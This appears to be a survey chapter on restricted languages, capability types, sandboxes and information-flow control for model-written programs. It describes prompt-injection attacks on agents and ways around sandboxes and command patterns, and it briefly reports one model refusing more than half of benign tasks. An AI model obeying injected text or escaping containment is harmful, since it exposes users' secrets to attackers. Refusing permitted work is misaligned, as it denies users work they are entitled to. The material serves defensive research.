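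The fixed format made programs more reliable. Across three benchmarks, at most 0.3% of VIRO's programs failed, compared with 3.5% to 6.8% for ViperGPT, in which the model writes unrestricted Python. Some of this difference may come from VIRO's retries.

For phrases about people, the table shows how often each system found the object when it was present and returned nothing when it was absent.

| System | Object present | Object absent | Average |
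|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 66.7% | 0.2% | 33.4% |
| Detector alone | 57.2% | 22.8% | 40.0% |
| VIRO without its result checks | 74.6% | 38.9% | 56.8% |
| VIRO | 71.9% | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no program | 91.7% | 47.3% | 69.5% |

Most of VIRO's improvement over the detector comes from breaking the phrase into operator calls. The result checks raise the score by about 11 points when the object is absent and lower it by almost 3 when it is present. ViperGPT scores so low on absent objects partly because it falls back on the whole picture when the detector finds nothing.

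The last row shows a general vision model, which Park and colleagues group with systems trained on labelled examples of the task. It answered directly, was told to return an empty list if the object was absent, and beat VIRO on average. Without that instruction, it recognised that an object was absent in only 3.1% of such cases. The instruction therefore made a larger difference to this model than all of VIRO's operators and checks made to the detector.

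VIRO's whitelist limits its programs to operators that examine a picture. The whitelist can't ensure that the object a program looks for, such as an elephant, is in the picture, and VIRO still returned a box for about half of the absent objects.

### TGMS: checking the plan and then the answer

*TGMS* (Zhang, 2026) answers questions about networks that change over time, such as records of who messaged whom. Its database stores both when each fact was true and when the database recorded it, so a user can ask what the records showed before a correction. TGMS uses a language model to write a plan and to report the result, but not within the operators. Ordinary software checks both the plan and the report.

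A plan is a small graph of steps. Each step calls one of 13 operators and may use the results of other steps, as long as there are no cycles. Suppose the question is how many accounts a message from account 17 could have reached in February. In simplified notation, the plan might be:

```
s1     = temporal_reachability(source="17", start="1 Feb", end="1 Mar")
s2     = compute("count", s1.rows)
answer = s2.value
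```

A step can refer to a field of an earlier result, but plans cannot contain general expressions, so even counting requires an operator.

Before anything runs, a verifier checks the plan's structure, its time arguments and its estimated cost. It also applies a grounding rule, which requires every identifier in the plan to appear in the task input or come from the result of an earlier step. Account 17 is in the question, so the plan above passes. If the model had written 71 by mistake, the verifier would reject the plan. The rule wouldn't catch a plan that confused two accounts if the question mentioned both.

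Zhang added another check after the first live run, in which every plan had valid inputs but none of the 22 tasks ran successfully. The plans referred to output fields that didn't exist, such as `count` where the operator returned `rows_total`. Each operator now declares its output fields, and the verifier rejects references to any others. With this check and an error message listing the allowed fields, 12 of the 22 tasks ran. Zhang also tried enforcing the plan format with constrained decoding, but this reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these tasks from 40.9% to 22.7%.

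After the plan runs, the model writes an answer in which each claim cites the steps that support it. A *claim checker* compares these claims with the *execution trace*, the record of what each step returned. It checks counts and values against the named fields, checks that each mentioned account appears in the cited results, and recomputes the order of events to check claims about it. It blocks answers whose claims fail these checks.

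The checker also has to account for whether the evidence is complete. In one live run, the reachability operator found 343 rows but returned only the first page of 100. The plan counted the rows on that page correctly, so a checker that compared only values would have accepted the count. TGMS marks such a result and every step that depends on it as incomplete, and never rates a claim based on that result as fully supported.

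Zhang tested the checker by adding errors to answers whose claims were all supported.

| Error added | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Count changed by one | 250 | 250 |
| Fabricated account | 250 | 250 |
| Value from the wrong version of the records | 60 | 60 |
| Count taken from an incomplete page | 15 | 15 |
| Claim cites the wrong step | 100 | 36 |
| Account missing from a list | 100 | 0 |

In the 64 wrong citations that passed, the cited step also happened to support the claim. The missing accounts are a more serious gap. The checker confirms that each account in the answer appears in the evidence, but it doesn't check that the answer includes every account it should.

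The main test ran 94 questions three times each. Without the checker, 21 of 270 answers (7.8%) had at least one unsupported claim, compared with none of 268 with the checker on. Overall accuracy was one percentage point lower with the checker on. The test used the same checker to decide which answers were unsupported, so the table of added errors is better evidence than the zero.

TGMS gave an answer with checkable claims in 71% of runs, but only 55% of those answers were correct. The rest were wrong even though their claims matched the trace, which can happen when the plan computes something other than what the user asked for. Program D has the same fault because it ignores the age of the reading.

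Overall, TGMS was right 40.8% of the time. The best alternative, in which the same model wrote free-form queries in Cypher, a query language for graphs, was right 15.2% of the time. Thirteen of the 94 questions were about corrected records, and the Cypher system got none of those right. Seven asked what the records showed before the correction, which it couldn't answer because its data held only the latest version. It also missed the other six, which asked about the current records. Zhang designed the questions and the operators together, so the result doesn't show how many real users' questions the 13 operators could express. The models were open-weight ones from 2024. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 13.8% with 7 billion parameters to 62.8% with 32 billion.

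### Sandboxes and command patterns

An operating-system sandbox limits a running process, mainly by controlling which files it can open and which network addresses it can contact. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run shell commands in one. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to a few directories and needs approval to contact a new domain. The limits also apply to every process the command starts, so they hold even if nobody has read the code.

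File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the user's private keys, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. OpenAI runs its coding agent, Codex, under a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

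A sandbox doesn't distinguish between calls by what they mean. If the hospital's prescription system is at a permitted address, a sandbox that filters by domain allows requests to read a prescription and requests to cancel it. A whitelist can include an operator for reading and leave out the one for cancelling. A sandbox still limits the damage when a designer has misjudged what an operator can do, so it makes sense to run the whitelist's interpreter inside one. The sandbox also has to cover everything that needs to be contained. In Claude Code it covers only shell commands, and the agent's own file tools and any connected tool servers run outside it.

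Pattern rules over shell commands resemble a whitelist but are much weaker, because they match only the command's text. In Claude Code, a rule such as `docker *` can exempt commands that start with `docker` from the sandbox, but it misses a script that calls `docker` internally. That miss is harmless because the script stays in the sandbox. If the rule were meant to forbid `docker`, the same miss would let the script run it.

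Patterns can also cover too much. One that matches an interpreter covers every program the interpreter can run, which brings back the problem of evaluating text as code. Anthropic warns users about such patterns and is especially cautious with `eval`, the shell's command for running text as code. Even if a rule approves `eval` followed by anything, the user still has to approve the exact command. The induction helps little with shell commands because the same command name can have very different effects depending on its arguments, the files around it and the programs it starts.

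### Reading and sending

Whitelisting two operators doesn't determine whether a program may combine them. For example, a whitelist might include `read`, which returns a confidential record, and `send`, which sends text to an outside address. Neither operator can leak the record alone, but a program can leak it by passing the output of `read` to `send`.

Checking each component of a system separately, such as each operator on a whitelist, gives no formal guarantee about the whole system. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes this problem by listing the orders in which a program can use distinct capabilities. A program with two operators can use `read` alone, `send` alone, `read` then `send`, or `send` then `read`. Even if each operator is safe alone, `read` then `send` may be unsafe, because neither operator could produce that sequence by itself. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a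 similar result for agents. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it by pooling their capabilities, when the goal requires several capabilities at once.

The induction argument still holds. E(`send`) covers every argument `send` can take, so it includes sending any text, and the union included the leak from the start. The designer could forbid any program that calls `send` after `read`, but this would also block a program that reads a record and then sends an unrelated message.

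Program C has the same structure, with `read_test` and `report` in the two roles. One solution is to narrow `read_test` so that it returns the value and the date without the confidential note. Program C would then refer to a field that doesn't exist, and a check on declared outputs like the one in TGMS would reject it. But then no program could use the note, even for a reader with permission to see it. To allow some uses and block others, the system has to track which values came from the note and where they go, which is called information-flow control.

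## Types that track what a program may touch

If a program may call both `read` and `send`, neither a whitelist nor a sandbox stops it from sending out what it reads. Odersky and colleagues point out that no sandbox boundary lies between a permitted read and a permitted send.

Information-flow control has to cover two kinds of flow. In a direct flow, the program copies a secret, or something computed from it, into an output. In an indirect flow, the program doesn't copy the secret but uses it to make a decision, such as whether to send a message, so anyone who sees the message learns something about the secret.

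TACIT and LACUNA, two systems built at EPFL in Lausanne, control both kinds of flow with capabilities. A *capability* is a value, such as a handle that opens one folder, that a program must hold to use a resource or cause an effect. A program can't forge a capability, so it has to receive one from code that already holds it. A *pure function* holds no capabilities, so it can compute a result from its input but can't write a file, contact a network or print anything.

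### Sealed values in TACIT

TACIT, the system by Odersky and colleagues, takes its name from "Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types". An agent sends it a piece of Scala code, and TACIT runs the code only if the Scala 3 compiler accepts it. The compiler uses an experimental feature called capture checking, which adds a *capture set* to each type. This is a list of the capabilities that a value of that type may use. Here are two functions and their types, where `f` is a capability to write one file and `Unit` means that a function returns nothing useful:

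```
(s: String) => f.write(s)        String ->{f} Unit
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase     String -> String
```

The first function uses `f`, so `f` appears in its type. The second has an empty capture set, which makes it pure. A capture set must include every capability the function uses, but it may also list some the function never uses.

TACIT puts confidential data inside a wrapper called `Classified`. In simplified form, its definition is:

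```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`T` and `U` stand for any types. The method `map` applies a function to the wrapped data and wraps the result again. The plain arrow in `T -> U` means the function must be pure. An agent's code can therefore shorten or search a secret document, but it can't send anything out while it has the text, and its result stays wrapped.

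Capture sets also limit how long a program can keep a capability. To open files, a program passes a block of code to `requestFileSystem`, which gives the block a capability for one folder and withdraws it when the block ends. The block can't return a function that keeps the capability for later use, because the function's type would have to mention the capability, and the compiler rejects any result whose type mentions it.

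People can still use wrapped data. When a program prints a wrapped value, TACIT shows the content on the user's terminal and sends the agent only the text `Classified(****)`. A program can also pass wrapped text to a trusted local model, for instance to summarise it, and the reply comes back wrapped. Neither the original text nor the reply reaches the cloud model that wrote the program.

### Why program C fails to compile

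Program C copies a laboratory entry's confidential note into a report. Suppose a designer moves the potassium example to TACIT. The value and date returned by `read_test` are ordinary data, and the note has type `Classified[String]`. The operator `report` accepts ordinary text and uses a capability for the report's output. The first line below is program C's last line, and the other two are attempts to get around the restriction:

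```
report(k.note)
k.note.map(n => report(n))
report(k.note.toString)
```

The compiler rejects the first line because `report` requires a `String` and the note is a `Classified[String]`. It rejects the second because `map` requires a pure function, and this one uses the capability for reports. The third line compiles, but converting a wrapped value to text always produces `Classified(****)`, so the report doesn't reveal the note.

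An indirect flow fails too. A program can use `map` to test whether the note contains the word "damaged", but the result is a wrapped true or false, which an ordinary `if` doesn't accept. So even if the note records that the sample was damaged, the program can't use that fact to withhold its public report unless the designer adds a trusted operator that releases that one fact.

Wrapping the note instead of removing it from `read_test` keeps it usable. Software acting for an authorised doctor can hold a capability that unwraps the note, while the agent's programs run without that capability.

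Programs D and E still compile because they use only the potassium value and its date, which are ordinary data, and the types don't limit how old a reading may be.

### What safe mode forbids

Full Scala has features that can hide a capability from the compiler. The compiler therefore checks agents' code in *safe mode*, which has six restrictions:

1. The code can't contain unchecked type conversions or pattern matches.
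2. It can't use Scala's module of unsafe capture operations.
3. It can't contain annotations that switch off checks.
4. It can't use reflection, which looks up parts of a program by name while the program runs.
5. It must compile with capture checking and strict handling of missing values, and the compiler must track every change to stored data.
6. It can use global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves.

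The first four prevent a program from disguising a value that holds a capability as one that doesn't. The fifth makes the capture sets complete, and the sixth stops the program from causing untracked effects through a library.

Safe mode allows exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because no compiler can rule out every division by zero or shortage of memory. An exception could leak information, so the runtime turns it into an ordinary failure value, which TACIT can wrap like any other value.

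A program could still reveal one bit of a secret by running longer for one value than for another. The types also don't apply to outside commands the program starts, so only TACIT's list of permitted commands limits the damage those can do. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend adding a sandbox.

### Leakage and task performance

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of secrets. For each model, they ran 131 trials in which either the request or the project's files contained an attempt to make the agent reveal a secret. They ran each trial once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as ordinary text. The completion figures cover the 120 trials that included a legitimate task.

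| Model | Secrets | No secret in output | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary text | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Ordinary text | 91.6% | 88.3% |

A perfect score in 131 trials can't rule out a leak rate of 2%. The type rule is a better reason for confidence because it applies to every program, including those nobody tested. Without wrapping, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about a suspicious instruction, so the higher completion rates with wrapping don't show that it helps with the work.

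They also measured performance on ordinary tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, typed Scala programs did better than standard tool calls for all three models in both domains tested, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The compiler rejected between 0.3% and 7.9% of the code snippets in these tests, which then needed another attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

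### LACUNA: typed gaps in a program

With TACIT, the model's code arrives from outside as a separate snippet, while *LACUNA* puts it inside a larger program. Where the program needs a value of type `T`, the developer writes `agent[T](task)`, with the task in plain English. When execution reaches this gap, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks the code as if the developer had typed it there. The compiler also checks capabilities, so a developer can let one gap read files and give the next no file access.

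The compiler accepts or rejects the code as a whole. In one example, an account holds 100, and the model must subtract 50 and return the new balance as an integer. The model's code subtracts 50 but then returns a sentence. The compiler rejects the code, so none of it runs and the balance stays at 100. STELP, which enforces some of its limits statement by statement, could have changed the balance before finding the fault. LACUNA sends the compiler's error messages back to the model, which can try again a limited number of times.

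LACUNA can also put a gap inside the function passed to `map`. In TACIT, the cloud model has to write that function without seeing the secret document, so it can't adapt the function to the document's contents. In LACUNA, a trusted local model can read the document and fill the gap at run time. The compiler requires this code to be pure as well, so the code can't send the text anywhere.

LACUNA's designers tested the compiler's part on about 400 cases, without using a model. Each case paired a host program with a snippet that was either correct or contained a mistake that models often make. All gave the expected result, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the implementation handles the faults the designers thought of.

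They then tried it with models on BrowseComp-Plus, 830 hard questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the compiler rejected 8.6% of generations, and the agent needed 0.7 retries per query on average and answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. The paper concludes that type checking did not reduce accuracy, but it reports no run without type checking for comparison.

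A comparison on τ²-bench was less favourable to LACUNA, which solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the benchmark's standard tool-calling agent solved 90.0% with the same model. The paper's abstract calls these results "on par", which is hard to accept for a gap of 14 points. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA and the standard agent solved 29.1% and 33.2% respectively.

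TACIT did slightly better than tool calling on the same benchmark, so typed code doesn't always lower performance. One difference is how often the models wrote invalid Scala. On retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the code that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for LACUNA, whereas at most 1.6% of TACIT's snippets needed a retry. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA's rejection rate reached 89% on telecom tasks. LACUNA's models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made correct code harder to write. Writing poor Scala doesn't make a model less safe under this scheme, but it does mean the model gets little done.

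### CaMeL: labels on data at run time

In a *prompt injection*, a model obeys instructions hidden in text that it was only supposed to read. TACIT limits what its agent's code can do, but it doesn't stop such text from changing the code that the agent writes next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to stop the text from changing the program at all.

CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a whole program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text for that program and returns values, but it can't call tools. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who wants to send today's schedule to their boss. The program reads the calendar, has a model without tools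 format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can change the wording of that email, but it can't add a second one, because the program was written before the entries were read.

CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with its origin and who may read it, and anything computed from the value inherits the label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy, which might block an email containing private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read it. These checks happen while the program runs, so a violation can stop a program that has already made other calls. CaMeL's version of Python also lacks user-defined functions, which the code in TACIT and LACUNA can use freely.

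TACIT and LACUNA's designers compared all three systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain injected instructions. The table gives the results with OpenAI's o4-mini model. The figures for CaMeL come from its own paper.

| | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks completed | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| Workspace tasks completed | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
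| Travel tasks completed | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's completion rates as comparable to CaMeL's, but with this model TACIT was over 20 percentage points behind on workspace and Slack tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the differences were smaller except on travel tasks, where CaMeL completed 1.4% and TACIT 64.3%.

CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that takes apart a tool's output before seeing any output, so it needs the tool's *return schema*, a description of the fields in the result. An ordinary agent can call the tool and look at the result. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked these schemas, and had to add them to get reasonable results. They consider this a modest task that a developer does once for each set of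 tools. TACIT's designers similarly declare the return type of each Scala method.

### Several agents working together

Peters-Gill and colleagues then found that CaMeL's protection fails when one agent gives tasks to others, even if every agent runs CaMeL. For example, a coordinating agent might get text from a database agent and include it in a request to a messaging agent. The coordinator's interpreter has labelled the text as untrusted, but the messaging agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model reads the text and may obey it.

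The problem is provably general under the mild assumption that users can ask an agent to use any of its tools and pass the result on. In any such system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some request lets that data change an agent's program.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, separates the instruction in each request from any data. The instruction goes to the second agent's privileged model, and the data go in named variables whose contents that model never receives. The interpreter blocks a request if its instruction depends on any tool's output. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an existing program runs, but can't add a new branch.

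Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of trials across five models. The rate was 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0.0% without protection, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have worked against it.

Agents completed clearly fewer tasks with the protection in place. AssetOpsBench has agents answer questions about industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo is a version of AgentDojo with several agents. The table leaves out Claude Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo because the model refused more than half of those tasks even when they contained no attack.

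| Benchmark and model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the performance loss as modest for the strongest models. That fits GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench, but Fable 5 lost about 20 points on the same tasks, and GPT-5.5 lost about 20 on MultiAgentDojo. They ran every test without data policies, so these figures include only the loss from fixing the program in advance.

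Most of the failures came from committing to a program in advance. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, while a CaMeL program can follow only the branches its author anticipated. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a different one. The calling program sometimes continued as if the data were correct, so CaMeL can report an unsupported conclusion even without an attack.

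### A theorem about information flow

Label tracking is easy to get slightly wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect flows. Suppose the variable `urgent` starts as false with a public label, and a program sets it to true if a confidential note contains a certain word. The interpreter marks `urgent` as secret only when that assignment runs. If the word is absent, `urgent` stays false and public, which reveals that the note doesn't contain the word. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

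Garby and colleagues designed a small formal language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, and proved that its labels always track flows of this kind. Each value has a label that records whether it is secret, untrusted, both or neither. The label of a result combines the labels of everything that influenced it, including the decisions that led to it. The conversation with the model also has a label, so once a secret enters the conversation, the model's later replies count as secret. The interpreter stops any program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

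The main theorem is a form of *noninterference*. According to the theorem, if two runs of the same program have inputs that differ only in their secret parts, they look the same to an observer who can see only public values, except that one may stop early or never finish. In the potassium example, replacing the confidential note with different text couldn't change the content of a finished public report.

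A language model's replies are random, so the theorem compares probabilities instead of single results. It states that there is one set of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, in which every result the observer can see is at least as likely as it is in either run. If both runs always finish, each run's probabilities already add up to 1, so they must equal the common set and therefore each other. If each run has a 2% chance of not finishing, the probability of any visible result can differ between the runs by at most 2 percentage points.

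Whether a run finishes can reveal something about a secret. One leak is small, but an agent that retries after every failure could repeat it many times. CaMeL's retry loop runs outside its label tracking. Garby and colleagues put their retry loop inside the language, and have the agent retry on simulated data until its program works before running it on the real data.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. Lean, a proof checker, has verified the proof, and the theorems describe the same interpreter that runs the agents.

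Some tasks require trusting untrusted data, such as paying a bill using the details in a file. For these, a program can *endorse* a value, which relabels it from untrusted to trusted. A second theorem states that endorsement can't expose secrets, whatever the program endorses, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the endorsed value deserves trust.

Garby and colleagues ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times. With GPT-5.2, their LLMbda agent completed 75.0% of runs, compared with 66.7% for CaMeL with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. The margins of error are around 20 points or more, so the first two figures are indistinguishable. With a second model, turning on CaMeL's policies lowered its completion rate from 70.8% to 37.5%. Attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded in 0.2% of runs, each time through data that the program had endorsed. Removing endorsement lowered the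 share of tasks completed by 10 and 12.5 points for the two models tested that way.

### Effort, trust and wrong policies

One objection to all these systems is that they take work to set up. Odersky and colleagues reply that TACIT's reusable library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, which developers write once. The interface for each customer-service domain took a few hundred more, about as much as the tool descriptions it replaced. The compiler infers most annotations and checks a typical snippet in under a second. Several of these researchers also designed capture checking, so another team would probably need longer to do the same work.

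Much of the work in using CaMeL is writing policies, because each tool has its own policy function in Python. Tallam and Miller (2025) argue in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that these functions would become inconsistent and hard to audit in an organisation with hundreds of tools. They suggest a dedicated policy language with shared rules but don't test whether it would help.

Another objection is that the guarantees depend on a compiler and library that may have bugs. Capture checking is experimental, and library authors can exempt a module from safe mode by declaring it safe themselves. Odersky and colleagues reply that the core type system has machine-checked proofs, and that researchers have proved a similar boundary sound for Rust. They accept that safe mode still needs its own proof. Garby and colleagues have a machine-checked theorem about their whole language, but they still must trust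 the library of tools. Their tests also simulated the tools inside the language, so the theorem doesn't cover connections to real outside services.

Even with a perfect compiler, the policy may be wrong. If the designer forgets to wrap the laboratory note, program C compiles and leaks it. The LACUNA paper similarly notes that the compiler enforces the permissions a developer grants but can't check whether a task needs them. An attacker may also persuade a model to misuse a capability that the task does need. In the paper's AgentDojo tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against LACUNA and never against TACIT or CaMeL.

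The main reply is that people can review these choices. Odersky and colleagues expect a person to read each agent's list of capabilities before it starts, and say that typed interfaces are short and readable enough for this. Garby and colleagues point out that every endorsement appears explicitly in the program, so a reviewer can find it. None of these papers measures how often developers choose the wrong labels or permissions, or how often reviewers catch these mistakes.

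## What a language gains and loses by being easy to check

A plan for TGMS is a small graph of calls to 13 operators, while TACIT accepts programs in a large part of Scala. Scala programs can carry out a wider range of tasks (*expressiveness*), but software can establish more about a TGMS plan before it runs (*verifiability*). Restricting a language usually trades some expressiveness for verifiability.

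A check for some property, such as never placing an order, is *sound* if every program it accepts has the property, and *complete* if it accepts every program that has the property. Neither quality is very useful alone, because a check can be sound by rejecting every program or complete by accepting every program.

### The argument for small languages

The case for making models write in small languages runs roughly as follows:

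1. A system should run a model-written program only after a check has shown that the program is safe.
2. The check must be automatic and must reach a verdict on every program, because models write far more programs than people can review.
3. The check must be sound, because otherwise some unsafe programs will run, and nearly complete, because otherwise it will block too much useful work.
4. For a language as rich as Python, no automatic check can be sound and complete and always reach a verdict.
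5. For a small enough language, such a check exists.
6. Models should therefore write in a small language.

The statement about Python is a theorem, and the one about small languages is easy to confirm for the smallest of them. But the argument doesn't account for checks that are nearly complete. It also assumes that the checker must establish safety from the program alone.

### From 64 cases to no general procedure

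Suppose a rule combines six yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether potassium is above 6.0 and whether the reading is at most 7 days old. The facts have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Software can check a program against the rule by running both on all 64 and comparing the results. This check is sound and complete, and takes a fraction of a second.

With 30 facts there are 2³⁰ cases, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that tests a million cases per second would need about 18 minutes, and with 50 facts it would need about 36 years. A *logic solver* is more practical. It treats the program and the rule as formulas and searches for a combination of facts on which they differ. Any combination it finds is a case the program gets wrong, and if it proves that none exists, the program follows the rule in every case. Solvers are usually quick because each dead end lets them exclude many combinations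 at once, though no known method is fast on every formula.

Many solvers can also reason about numbers. Given program D and the written potassium rule, a solver might return a reading of 6.1 that is 8 days old. Program D reports "stop the drug" for that reading, but the rule doesn't allow it.

Some properties of a program depend only on what it does, not on how its text is written. In a language with unbounded loops and memory, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. Henry Gordon Rice published this result, known as *Rice's theorem*, in 1953.

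No checker can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program will ever place an order. Suppose one could. For any program q that only computes, we could write a new program that runs q and then calls `place_order`. The new program places an order exactly when q finishes, so the checker could decide whether q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

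A whitelist gets around the theorem by checking only the program's text. It rejects every program that mentions `place_order`, including those that would never reach the call, so it is sound but incomplete. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, since their memory is finite, but this helps little in practice because even a single kilobyte can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different contents.

Other languages fall between these extremes.

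| Language | Does every program finish? | Can software always decide whether a program gives the required answer on every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules over 6 yes-or-no facts | Yes | Yes, by trying 64 cases |
| Rules over 30 yes-or-no facts | Yes | Yes, in practice with a solver |
| Arithmetic with bounded loops | Yes | Only for inputs up to a chosen size |
| Datalog, a database rule language | Yes | No |
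| Full Python | No | No |

A program fixes the number of repetitions of a bounded loop before the loop starts. For inputs up to a chosen size, software can therefore write out every repetition and give the result to a solver. This method doesn't extend to inputs of every size, even though all the programs finish. For example, a program might take a number n, try all whole numbers up to n in some equation, and return "yes" if it finds a solution and "no" otherwise. It returns "no" for every n exactly when the equation has no solution, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no procedure can decide, for all such equations, whether a solution exists.

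Datalog programs consist of rules that add facts to a database. For example, one rule might add the fact that x reaches y if x links to y, and another that x reaches z if x links to y and y reaches z. The database applies the rules until they add nothing new. This always finishes, because a finite database has only finitely many pairs. But no procedure can decide whether two Datalog programs give the same answers on every database. *WHIEL* (Comer, Shen and colleagues, 2027) describes the class such problems belong to. If the programs differ, software that tries one database after another will eventually find one on which their answers differ, but if they agree, no procedure is guaranteed to confirm it.

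How easily a program can be checked therefore depends on what is being checked as well as on the language. Software can easily establish which tables a Datalog program reads, because their names are in its text. A whitelist guarantees limits on a program's effects just as easily, even in languages far too expressive for anyone to decide whether a program's answers are right.

### What the restriction costs

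The most obvious loss is that some tasks become impossible. If `read_test` returns only the latest reading, no program in the potassium language can check whether potassium has risen at each of the last three tests. The designer can add an operator for this, as TGMS has one for counting, but the new operator is then a trusted component. Adding one is usually worthwhile if many programs will use it, because a person can test it once. Adding operators doesn't help with a task that nobody foresaw.

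A restriction also blocks valid programs. By Rice's theorem, any sound check of behaviour in a Turing-complete language must reject some valid programs if the check always terminates. In practice, most models wrote worse programs under the TypeScript tool that Biagiola and colleagues tested.

A language can also be easy to check and hard to write in. Egolf and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 433 tasks that asked for a controller, a machine that must respond to a stream of inputs in a way that satisfies a formula. GPT-5 wrote its answers in two notations. AIGER describes a circuit gate by gate, and every AIGER circuit is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. SMV is a higher-level language that can also describe nondeterministic machines, so each SMV answer needs an extra check.

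| GPT-5's answers | AIGER | SMV |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | 229 |
| Syntax errors | 145 | 51 |
| Violated the formula | 48 | 40 |
| Verifier ran out of time | 0 | 41 |
| No answer within the token limit | 90 | 72 |

GPT-5 solved 50% more tasks in the richer notation, but the verifier could no longer reach a verdict on every answer. The check for determinism also ran out of time on four of the 229 correct answers, and Egolf and colleagues had to confirm those by hand. A symbolic tool, ltlsynt, produced solutions for 396 of the tasks.

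Answers to the 171 distributed-protocol tasks had to pass both a grammar check and a verifier. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, could keep trying for ten minutes per task but received no feedback. It solved 102 tasks with the grammar and 133 without it. About 30% of its responses under the grammar broke the rules. GPT-5 never broke them but also solved more tasks without the grammar, so formatting errors aren't the only reason the grammar lowered scores. PolySemist, a symbolic tool that searches through the programs a grammar allows, solved 140.

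On 42 tasks about recursive functions, the models didn't have to follow a grammar. GPT-5 and the symbolic tool each solved 41, and Qwen solved 39. The verifier in these tests was weaker, because no procedure can decide correctness for such functions in general. It searched for counterexamples and passed a program if it found none.

### Leaving room to reason

A strict grammar can also prevent a model from writing out the steps it needs to reach an answer. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *CRANE*. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits the depth of computation behind each token. A longer computation has to be spread over more tokens, which record the intermediate steps.

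If the grammar allows only a finite set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", the model can write only a limited number of tokens, however long the question is. Banerjee and colleagues proved that a model restricted this way can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a moderate number of gates, each of which tests whether enough of its inputs are on.

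Complexity theorists widely believe that this class excludes the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way links has a route from one point to another. If they are right, no amount of training would let a model that must answer immediately be right on networks of every size. The limit disappears if the model may write out its steps first, because for any computation that takes a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input, some model of fixed depth can carry it out at one step per token.

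The remedy is to enlarge the grammar so that it requires reasoning first, followed by an answer that still has the required form. The CRANE algorithm does this by letting the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, applying the answer grammar until the closing marker, and then letting the model write freely again.

Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on mathematical word problems that require a formula as the answer. Across nine open-weight models, CRANE was 3 to 18 percentage points more accurate than constraining the whole output, and 2 to 10 points more accurate than unconstrained reasoning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CRANE scored 38% and both alternatives scored 29%. For that model, 18% of formulas were malformed under unconstrained reasoning, compared with 6% under CRANE.

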